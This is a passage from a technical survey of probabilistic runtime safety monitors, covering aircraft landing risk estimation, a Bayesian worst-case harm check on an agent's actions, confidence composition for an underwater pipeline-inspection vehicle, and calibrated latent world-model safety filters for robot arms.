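The same position on the runway can lead to a near-collision or to none, so a landing does not have deterministic dynamics. Skurka and colleagues compared their interval monitor with this neural approach and with a simpler regression that estimates risk from observations, using the same amount of training data for all three. The results below are for a landing model with 1,170 states, 15 observations and a horizon of 25 steps, and for a coarse version with some of the system's variables hidden from the learner. Each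 figure is averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms | Missed dangers (coarse) | False alarms (coarse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
| Interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.675 | 0.197 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.754 | 0.172 |
| Neural, with conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.317 | 0.591 |

The high miss rates come partly from the averaging, which includes thresholds so high that almost nothing triggers an alarm. If each run's label, dangerous or safe, is the same at every threshold, the average false-alarm rate equals the mean risk the monitor assigned to safe runs, and one minus the average miss rate equals the mean risk it assigned to dangerous runs. On that assumption, the ideal monitor assigned a mean risk of 0.275 to dangerous runs and 0.164 to safe ones. Even a monitor with exact probabilities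 can tell little about the next 25 steps from 15 unclear observations.

The interval monitor came close to this limit and was slightly overcautious. The neural monitor missed fewer dangers mainly because it assigned high risks to all runs, with a mean of about 0.5 even for safe ones. Skurka and colleagues attribute these high estimates to the monitor's design for deterministic systems. The regression gave dangerous runs a lower risk than the ideal monitor did.

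The interval monitor had an advantage in the comparison because its learner received the list of states and possible transitions in advance, while its rivals did not. In the coarse versions, this list is incomplete and the convergence proof no longer applies. In a coarse version of a snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor clearly underestimated some risks, although less often than the ordinary hidden Markov model. The averages also provide little information about the very low thresholds that an airline would use.

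Skurka and colleagues also had trouble with larger landing models. No method learned a reasonable monitor for one with 10,760 states, and learning did not finish within 12 hours for one with 21,520. They suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in these models, which still had far more of them than real air traffic does.

*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) extends the neural approach to random behaviour. In one example, a car at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and only going straight on is dangerous. A single prediction interval covering all three outcomes would be too wide to be useful. The paper's method, GenQPM, generates many possible futures using a diffusion model, a type of neural network that produces samples from random noise. It then sorts these futures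 by manoeuvre and calculates a separate interval for each manoeuvre, with a guarantee that holds even for rare ones. For the landing, this could separate the case where a vehicle waits from the case where it crosses. But GenQPM starts from a known current state, so the aircraft would still have to infer the vehicle's position from its cameras.

### The worst case over plausible theories

An interval model allows for wrong probabilities but not for a missing state or transition. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking an AI system's actions with a similar worst-case rule, applied to whole theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts the data and gives a probability of harm for each action, and Bayes' rule updates the theory's plausibility as data arrive. The check rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory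 gives it a probability of harm above a set limit.

To decide which theories count, Bengio and colleagues rank them from most to least plausible. With pₙ for the probability of the nth theory, that theory counts if

pₙ ≥ α(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four theories about ground traffic, and each gives a probability of harm if the aircraft continues its landing:

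| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm if the landing continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, is about 0.03. With α = 0.05, theories A, B and C are included, and the worst-case probability of harm is 0.20. Lowering α to 0.004 adds D and raises the worst case to 0.90.

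Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst case is at least as high as the true probability of harm at all times. This holds because, when the data come from the true theory, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For a 95% guarantee when the true theory has a prior of 0.1, α must be below 0.005, so theory D has to be included.

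The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. If it is missing, its prior is 0 and no value of α satisfies the condition. This corresponds to the requirement that the true system lie inside the intervals. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also gives each theory a smaller prior, so α has to be smaller and more theories count.

Bengio and colleagues observed the effect in a simulated game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten actions to earn a reward, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Any of 1,024 equally likely rules could determine how the actions produced rewards. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a check that used the average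 probability of harm. For this game, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, which is extremely cautious.

More data can rule out an alarming theory only if it predicts different data from the other theories. Suppose theory D agrees with theory A except that it predicts drivers will cross without permission whenever the runway lights fail. If the lights never failed in the recorded landings, the records cannot distinguish the two theories, however many landings they cover. On the first night with failed lights, the check would follow theory D and break off the landing, even if drivers would have waited.

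Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the system. At the airport, someone would have to observe how drivers behave when the lights are out, ideally with no aircraft on approach, though drivers might behave differently when there is one.

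## An underwater vehicle that scores the assumptions of its own proof

The landing monitor estimated danger directly from a model of the traffic. A monitor can instead start from a safety proof that engineers completed before the mission, and estimate the probability that the proof's premises still hold. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. The vehicle has to follow the pipeline at the constant distance that gives the sharpest sonar images, and avoid obstacles without losing the pipeline.

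The vehicle has one sonar facing forward and another facing sideways. A learned program finds obstacles in the forward image and estimates the distance to the nearest one. Another uses the side image to estimate the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipeline. A neural network steers the vehicle using these estimates. Ruchkin and colleagues modelled the vehicle and its surroundings and used a tool called Verisig to verify that the model meets the mission's requirements. The perception software was too complex to include in the model, so the proof assumes that the software is accurate.

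### Six premises and two cases

The proof depends on six premises. Some matter only when the detector reports an obstacle, others only when it does not.

| Premise | Matters with no obstacle reported | Matters with an obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the vehicle's true state is one from which the proof succeeded | yes | yes |
| A2: the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, within an error bound | yes | yes |
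| A3: the reported distance to an obstacle is accurate within a bound | no | yes |
| A4: the reported distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate within bounds | yes | yes |
| A5: the detector misses no obstacle | yes | no |
| A6: the detector reports no obstacle that is not there | no | yes |

Four of the six concern perception, a minor subject in Li and colleagues' survey. The vehicle cannot check them directly. A3, for example, requires that

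|D_T − D_O| ≤ ε

where D_T is the true distance to an obstacle, D_O is the distance the detector reports and ε is the error the proof allows. All the vehicle's information about D_T comes through the same sonar and detector. Suppose that ε is 2 metres and the detector reports 20. The true distance may be 19 metres, in which case A3 holds, or 12, in which case it does not. As with the intruder's speed, comparing successive readings would not reveal a constant error.

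Each monitor therefore reports a confidence, an estimate of the probability that a premise holds. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest deriving it from Kalman filters and similar estimators, or from neural networks' confidence scores for their classifications, though no score can add information missing from the sonar image.

If the monitor required all six premises at every moment, its overall confidence would be needlessly low. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore consider when the failure of each one could endanger the mission. If the detector reports an obstacle, it has not missed it, so A5 is irrelevant. If it reports none, it cannot have raised a false alarm, so A6 is irrelevant. A3 is irrelevant too, because the controller is not using an obstacle's distance. The proof therefore applies if

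(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

The paper's explanation supports this version. Its printed formula swaps A5 and A6, apparently by mistake. A6 is automatically true when the detector reports nothing, so a monitor that followed the printed formula would ignore missed obstacles exactly when they are dangerous.

Even the corrected formula treats detection as a single yes or no. If the detector reports one rock but misses a nearer one, A5 fails while the formula omits A5. The formula covers this case only if A3 refers to the nearest obstacle, whether or not the detector has found it.

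### Why confidences cannot simply be multiplied

When the detector reports an obstacle, five premises have to hold. Suppose each has a confidence of 0.95 and these confidences are accurate. If the premises fail independently, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. But premises about the same component rarely fail independently. Murky water can blur the forward sonar image and cause both a false report and a wrong distance, so A3 and A6 tend to fail together.

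Over 1,000 such moments, each premise fails in 50. If all five fail in the same 50 moments, they all hold in the other 950. If no two ever fail at once, some premise fails in 250 moments and all five hold in 750. When we don't know how the failures depend on each other, the probability that all five premises hold can be anywhere from 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 to 0.95.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for assessing safety arguments, turns this into a rule. Engineers may multiply confidences if the claims are independent. Otherwise they can add up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and treat the total as the worst case. Here multiplying gives a confidence only about 0.02 above that worst case, so excessive caution is the greater risk. If the true probability is 0.95 and the vehicle surfaces whenever its confidence falls below 0.9, a reported 0.77 would end the mission unnecessarily.

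Long lists of premises require very high confidence in each. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to seven components of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for an advanced AI model. Each component needed a confidence of about 99.3% to give 95% overall. Adding up doubts gives a lower limit on overall confidence that holds whether or not the components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues state that this rule also assumes independence.

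### Combining calibrated monitors

These calculations are only as good as the individual confidences. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments when it reports 0.9, the premise holds in 90%. In a follow-up, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, calibrate each monitor separately and then combine the results. To correct a raw confidence m, they use a standard formula called Platt scaling:

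m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · ln(m / (1 − m)) + d))

They choose c and d to fit past cases where they know whether the premise held. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, a raw confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which suits a monitor whose raw confidences are too extreme.

For two premises that must both hold, one way to combine the calibrated confidences M₁ and M₂ is to multiply them. Let e₁ and e₂ be the monitors' largest calibration errors, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their reports. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the product's average calibration error is at most

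max(4e₁e₂, σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

If both monitors have a largest error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14. The proof covers only two premises and assumes that the premises are independent at any given value of the combined confidence. It also assumes that the combined confidence adds no information about either premise beyond what that premise's monitor provides, and that knowing the combined confidence does not make either monitor's reports more variable.

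Ruchkin and colleagues describe the independence condition as conservative unless the premises share a cause of failure. That exception fits backups, where only one of two premises must hold. If two sensors each work with probability 0.95, the probability that at least one works is 0.9975 when they fail independently, but only 0.95 when they always fail together. When both premises must hold, a shared cause instead makes the product of their probabilities too low, which is the safer error.

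An average error can hide dangerous overestimates, so the follow-up also measures overconfidence, the largest amount by which a reported confidence p exceeds the true probability:

max over p of [p − P(A | M = p)]

The proved limit on this error is weak. If the product of the two confidences is x, the probability that both premises hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), which is about 0.72 when x is 0.9 and both errors are 0.05. The limit is weak partly because the proof allows both confidences to be as low as 0.9, which would make their product 0.81 instead of 0.9.

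### A stuck fin in a simulator

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simpler mission without obstacles. In a detailed simulator, the vehicle heads towards the pipeline and must turn sharply to avoid coming too close. It counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. A fin has a 33% chance of sticking, which limits the turn.

The proof rests on two premises. The first is that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the region from which the proof succeeded. A particle filter monitors this premise. It tracks many guesses about the hidden state, moves each one as the model predicts and gives more weight to those that fit the sonar readings. The confidence in the premise is the share of the weight inside the region. The second premise is that the vehicle behaves consistently with the model, which another monitor tests against the last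 four observations.

Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data from 194 runs, tested them on the other half and repeated this 20 times. The table compares the reported confidences with actual safety. The ranking score is the probability that a random safe moment received a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average calibration error | Largest overestimate | Ranking score |
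|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Square of the product | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The product ranked moments only slightly better than the position monitor alone, but it reduced the largest overestimate from 0.32 to 0.18. With an overestimate of 0.18, a reported probability of 0.9 would mean a true probability of 0.72. The last two methods in the table had an advantage because they learned from records of both monitors and both premises together. With the other combinations, different teams can develop and calibrate their monitors separately.

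Engineers can make the monitors more cautious by penalizing overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this made the product underestimate safety at every level of confidence, but its average error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. In a second test, with a simulated car that has to gather speed to climb a hill, the heavier penalty left the largest overestimate at 0.18. One monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious in its reports above 0.9, which a controller would be most likely to trust. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences to give early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

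### When confidence is a lower bound on safety

The central claim of Ruchkin and colleagues is that confidence in the premises is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. If A means that all the required premises hold, then

P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe | A) + P(not A) × P(safe | not A)

The proof makes P(safe | A) equal to 1, and the last term cannot be negative, so P(safe) is at least P(A). If the premises hold with probability 0.8 and the vehicle would stay safe in 30% of the remaining cases, P(safe) is 0.86. The bound was tighter in the simulations, where the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time when its premises failed, and the car stayed safe 18% of the time.

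But the monitor reports an estimate of P(A), which may be too high. The follow-up proves that overconfidence about safety is no greater than overconfidence about the premises, so a monitor that never overestimates P(A) gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves a similar result for monitors that estimate safety from a belief about the current state. That result requires the belief to be calibrated and the model to err toward overestimating danger.

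Calibration depends on the cases engineers used for it. Suppose a reported probability of 0.9 was accurate in simulations where a fin stuck in a third of the runs. If fins stuck in half of real missions and everything else stayed the same, the true probability for that same report would be about 0.82.

Like the conformal guarantee for neural monitors, calibration holds on average across conditions. Suppose the monitor reports 0.95 at 1,000 moments. In 900 of them the water is clear and the premises hold 99% of the time, and in the other 100 it is murky and they hold 59% of the time. The overall rate is 95%, so the monitor is calibrated, but a vehicle that spends the day in murky water has a much lower chance of safety than the monitor reports.

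A missing premise breaks the argument at a different step, because P(safe | A) is then no longer 1. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore make the claim only when the list of premises that might fail is complete. Suppose the proof also depends on an unlisted premise, that obstacles stay still, but in 5% of encounters another vehicle moves into the path and causes a collision. If the listed premises hold with probability 0.98, the probability of safety may be as low as 0.93, and no monitor measures the difference.

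A broad premise such as A2 gives some protection against causes that nobody listed. A strong current or a tangled rope changes how the vehicle responds to commands, so the premise's monitor may detect the problem without identifying the cause. But the monitor can detect it only after the response has changed, and it will miss another vehicle's movement, which does not affect the response.

The confidence also covers the premises only up to the present, but safety depends on what happens next. A fin that works now may stick in ten seconds. Ruchkin and colleagues left the relation between confidence and the time ahead to future work.

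### Revising a safety argument during operation

Evidence from operation can also change the written argument for a system's safety. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching monitors to individual claims, so that a claim reopens for review if confidence in it falls below a threshold such as 0.95. So far they have implemented only the pre-deployment part of the scheme, using a nuclear inspection robot as the example.

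*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for updating the confidence. Subjective logic divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the three shares are r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2), so uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use the example of a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. Suppose it then performs badly in 2 of 10 video frames on the road. If the monitor just added these frames to the test counts, the estimated success rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They therefore add a penalty that immediately moves part of the belief to disbelief, while frames without violations restore belief only gradually. The monitor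 responds faster, but its result departs from Bayes' rule by design. Engineers would have to calibrate that result before treating it as a lower bound on safety.

The penalty also requires a way to identify when the detector has failed. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues ran their experiment in a simulator that reports the position of every cone, and counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. On a real road, nothing records the cones that the detector missed, the same difficulty as with A5. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although an object that hides the cones in one group may still hide them in the next.

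The murky-water problem requires separate confidences for different conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each situation, such as a clear day or a foggy dawn. A detector of people in street scenes had an overall detection rate of 65%, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people. From those 22 cases, the method estimates a rate of 25% with high uncertainty.

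If the monitor is unsure which situation it is in, it splits each result between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If clear weather has a probability of 80% and fog 20%, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the fog count. This ignores that the miss is itself evidence about the weather. If the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fog after a miss from 20% to 35%. Splitting the miss 80/20 therefore makes the detector look better in fog than it is. Herd and colleagues did not test this in the simulation they used to check the method, because the situation was always known.

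Herd and colleagues tested the effect of putting clear-day results in the wrong count. Estimates for the difficult situations rose, especially where there was little data. By the method's formula, moving 1% of the clear-day results into the count for fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated detection rate from 25% to 51%. It would also reduce the stated uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the inflated estimate would appear better supported. Herd and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. They also acknowledge that the overall estimate leaves out situations that nobody has listed or encountered.

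## A cooking robot that cannot see heat or contents

The engineers of the underwater vehicle chose its state variables, such as position and heading, before they stated any premises about them. When a robot learns from camera images, training often determines which quantities it tracks, and may leave out one that matters for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that had to heat wax without overheating it and tilt a bottle without spilling rice.

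### A state learned from images

A latent world model has two learned parts. An encoder E compresses each camera image o into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A second network f predicts the next latent state z′ if the robot takes action a. Engineers then add a classifier ℓ, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, which converts z into a safety margin r that is positive for safe states and negative for failures:

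z = E(o), z′ ~ f(z, a), r = ℓ(z)

A safety filter uses these predictions to check each action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. One type learns a value Q for every action, the lowest margin that will occur if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

Q(z, a) = min{r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

If the margins along the safest continuation are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, Q is 0.2. The filter permits the action if Q is above a threshold and otherwise switches to a learned fallback, the action with the highest Q. A simpler type of filter simulates the proposed motion a short way ahead and permits it only if the predicted probability of failure stays below a threshold.

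Both types depend entirely on what z contains. The Kalman filter for tyre friction had an entry for μ, with a variance that grew during gentle driving. A world model trained on colour images has no entry for temperature unless temperature helps reproduce or predict those images. Without that entry, the model has no variance for temperature, so its output cannot show that the temperature is uncertain. Kim and colleagues call a variable that is in the learned state but has an uncertain value a known unknown, and a variable missing from that state an unknown unknown.

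They distinguish two resulting problems. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether the system is violating a safety limit now. In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but cannot reliably predict it.

### Wax on a hotplate

In the wax experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax counted as overheated above 72°C. This created an estimation gap, because a colour camera may show that some of the wax has melted but does not measure its temperature. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and thermal images, using 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan. In the tests, the ordinary controller held the pan still, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

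The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had thermal images, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 when it had only colour images. The colour-only filter did switch to its fallback, but its learned fallback usually left the pan on the hotplate.

The colour-only model's predictions help to explain this. For one recorded lift, it wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. In a larger test of predictions 16 steps ahead, it predicted overheating in about one in six of the cases that stayed safe, while the model with thermal images did so in fewer than one in 200. If the model predicts similar outcomes for lifting the pan and leaving it, training does not steer the fallback towards lifting.

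In a simulation, a vehicle started in a hot zone and had to leave before it overheated. Colour images showed the damage only after it had left, so the filter trained on them learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where it overheated without looking burnt in the images. With thermal images, the filter learned to drive out.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice experiment, the robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. A colour camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle contains any, so a spill is hard to predict from images alone. A touch sensor on the robot's finger provides some evidence of the contents before any rice comes out.

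Kim and colleagues trained both models on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. They then let the arm tilt a full bottle 50 times without a filter and recorded the probability of failure that each model predicted for every short sequence of actions that caused a spill. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of these sequences, while the model with touch sensing did so for only one.

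Half of the training bottles were empty, so a moderate probability would have been reasonable for a bottle of unknown contents. Probabilities below 20% just before a spill were too low even for a model that could not tell full bottles from empty ones.

### How much an image reveals about safety

To detect an estimation gap before a robot goes into service, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y, "safe" or "unsafe":

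I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty about it before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the image removes, from 0 if the image gives no information about the label to 1 if it fully determines the label.

In the 16-step wax test, about 10% of cases were unsafe. At that rate the entropy is

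H(Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

An image that removes 22% of this uncertainty leaves 0.37 bits, and one that removes 80% leaves 0.09. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for real images, so Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and calculate how much its predictions reduce the uncertainty. The result is a lower limit, because a better classifier might reduce the uncertainty further.

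| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, thermal | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

Accuracy understates how much worse colour images are than thermal ones for the wax (0.870 against 0.969). If 10% of the images show overheated wax, a program that always answers "safe" has an accuracy of 0.900. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe images. With 10% unsafe images, the colour classifier's balanced accuracy of 0.626 means that it recognised only about a third of the overheated wax. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so balanced accuracy also shows the estimation gap.

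The thermal score is high because Kim and colleagues derived the labels from the brightness of the thermal images. The low score for colour is more informative, but it could mean either that the colour images lack the evidence or that the encoder discards it.

The test concerns only the present label, so it cannot detect a gap in prediction. For rice, colour images score 0.962 because they show spilled rice clearly, yet the colour-only model predicted spills poorly. To detect such a gap, Kim and colleagues compare predictions 16 steps ahead with the actual outcomes. Even in this comparison, the two rice models had almost the same overall score, probably because most cases were easy. The difference appeared only in the cases where the models disagreed, and the model with touch sensing was right in about 75% of those. A test set therefore needs enough cases in which the hidden variable decides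 the outcome.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

One remedy for the estimation gap uses the thermal camera only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to reproduce both colour and thermal images from colour images alone, so it needed only the colour camera in operation. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although their 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 80%.

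After the extra training, the colour images removed 15% of the uncertainty, slightly less than before. But predictions of what actions would do improved from 0.899 to 0.943 on a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.986 for the model that received thermal images. Lifting a pan off a hotplate reduces the danger at any temperature, so a fallback can learn to lift without knowing how hot the wax is.

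Knowing when to lift does require the temperature. Assuming brightness in the thermal images rises evenly with temperature, the filter with a thermal camera intervened at about 71°C on average, with a spread of 1.5 degrees. The filter with thermal training but only a colour camera intervened earlier and less consistently, at about 67°C on average with a spread of 4 degrees. Thermal training without a thermal camera would therefore not be enough for a recipe that needs wax between 69 and 71°C. It would also fail where the right action depends on the hidden variable, for example if the robot had to add heat to cool wax and remove it from hot wax.

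### A threshold from fifty spills

For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and used conformal calibration to set the filter's threshold from the 50 recorded spills. They wanted the filter to permit at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each spill, take the highest failure probability p that the model predicted for the action sequence that caused it.
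2. Calculate the score 1 − p, which is high when the model failed to foresee the spill, and sort the 50 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position ⌈(50 + 1) × (1 − 0.12)⌉ = ⌈44.88⌉ = 45. This corresponds to the sixth-lowest predicted probability.
4. Use that probability as the threshold ε, and permit a new action sequence only if its predicted probability of failure is below ε.

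The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch sensing. Because the colour-only model assigned very low probabilities to some real spills, its filter had to block almost everything.

The guarantee holds because, if a new spill is exchangeable with the 50 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when they are all ranked by predicted probability. The filter permits the new spill only if it ranks among the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. This figure is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 50 spills, the true rate for a particular threshold typically differs from it by four or five percentage points.

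Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Model | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: pour went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target, but the colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours. It permitted pouring almost equally often with full and empty bottles, which Wan and colleagues proved is unavoidable when the observations are nearly identical. Calibration can lower both rates together, but widening the gap between them requires better evidence.

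The 12% target limits the share of would-be spills that the filter permits, not the share of permitted pours that spill. With 100 full and 100 empty bottles, the colour-only filter would permit 14 spills and 18 harmless pours, so 44% of permitted pours would spill, compared with 50% without a filter. The colour-only filter therefore prevents spills mainly by preventing pouring. With touch sensing, 14 of 74 permitted pours, or 19%, would spill.

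The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble the calibration set. All 50 spills involved full bottles and a single controller that Kim and colleagues had trained to spill. A half-full bottle, or a controller that tilts more slowly, might produce spills with lower predicted probabilities. More than 12% of them could then pass the threshold, and the filter could not detect this in advance.

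### Where the caution comes from

A cautious filter can keep a robot from finishing its task, partly because of how the filter intervenes. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched between the ordinary controller and a fallback prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of trials and still succeeded in only 38%.

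Their alternative looks for the action closest to the proposed one that does not use up the safety margin too quickly. With a small reserve ε and a number α below 1, an action a is acceptable if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

where a_safe is the fallback. If the fallback's value is 0.45, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, any action with a value of at least 0.39 is acceptable. This filter also prevented every spill, but the arm succeeded in 80% of trials and stalled in 20%. The improvement depended on a margin that changes gradually. With an ordinary classifier, whose output jumps from safe to unsafe, the same search succeeded in only 38%.

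The encoder can also make a filter too cautious. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a block that appeared only in the camera images. They compared three ways of using safety labels and calibrated each filter to permit about 2% of dangerous actions. The last column gives results with a planner that reached 72% of its goals without a filter.

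| Use of the safety labels | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions involving the block permitted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on an unchanged world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| To train the world model as well | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder for safety | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The test of whether each encoder kept information about the block used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair, because the encoder had discarded information about the block even though the block was visible in the images. The filter with a separate encoder decided correctly for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

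All three filters met the 2% target overall, but the one on the unchanged world model permitted 15% of the dangers caused by the block. It still met the target because the guarantee, like that of the neural monitors, holds only on average, and most of the dangers involved walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's measured position. Even a classifier given the exact state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, so the refusal rates depend on the trained classifiers as well as the encoders.

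A stronger guarantee also reduces how often a monitor can certify safety. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that estimate distances from images and subtract a calibrated error margin. They were tested on overhead images generated from recorded Waymo traffic data. One rule required enough clearance in front of the car throughout the previous 1.6 seconds, which was true at practically every moment. With a 90% guarantee for one randomly chosen moment per recording, one monitor certified 86% of moments as safe. When the 90% guarantee had to cover every moment of a recording together, it certified only 41%. A second design fell from 74% to 66%.

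### Error bounds and the missing variable

When engineers have listed a hidden variable, they can use calibration to bound the error of its estimate directly. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, simulated a vehicle that had to avoid round obstacles with noisy position readings and no speed sensor. They recorded the largest estimation error in each of 500 runs where they knew the true state. They then sorted these errors from smallest to largest and, for a 95% guarantee, used the one at position ⌈501 × 0.95⌉ = 476, which was 0.0742.

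The filter then treats each obstacle, of radius 2, as slightly larger than it is. Each score covers a whole run, so the bound holds at all sampling times of a new run with at least 95% probability. A further allowance covers movement between samples. The observed safety rate was above 95%, which Jahanshahi and Chen attribute to cautious assumptions elsewhere in the calculation.

This method needs the true state during calibration. Engineers could measure the wax's temperature with a thermometer, but they would also need a temperature estimate to compare with the measurement, and the colour-only world model does not produce one.

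Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, avoid the need for true states by calibrating the error within the latent state, comparing the predicted z with the z that the encoder calculates from the next image. They allow a δ/T chance of an error outside the bounds at each step, to keep the total chance over T steps below δ. A limit of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration cases. The guarantee assumes that errors during controlled operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so the team collects that data from runs with varied starting points and goals.

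A filter can also adjust its error bound during operation. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) use the worst safety value among all latent states within a certain distance of the predicted one. They widen that distance when predictions prove wrong, using the rule

α_new = α + λ(target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and the bound covers a share 1 − α of past errors. With a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. One miss in five keeps α steady, so the long-run miss rate approaches 20% even if conditions change.

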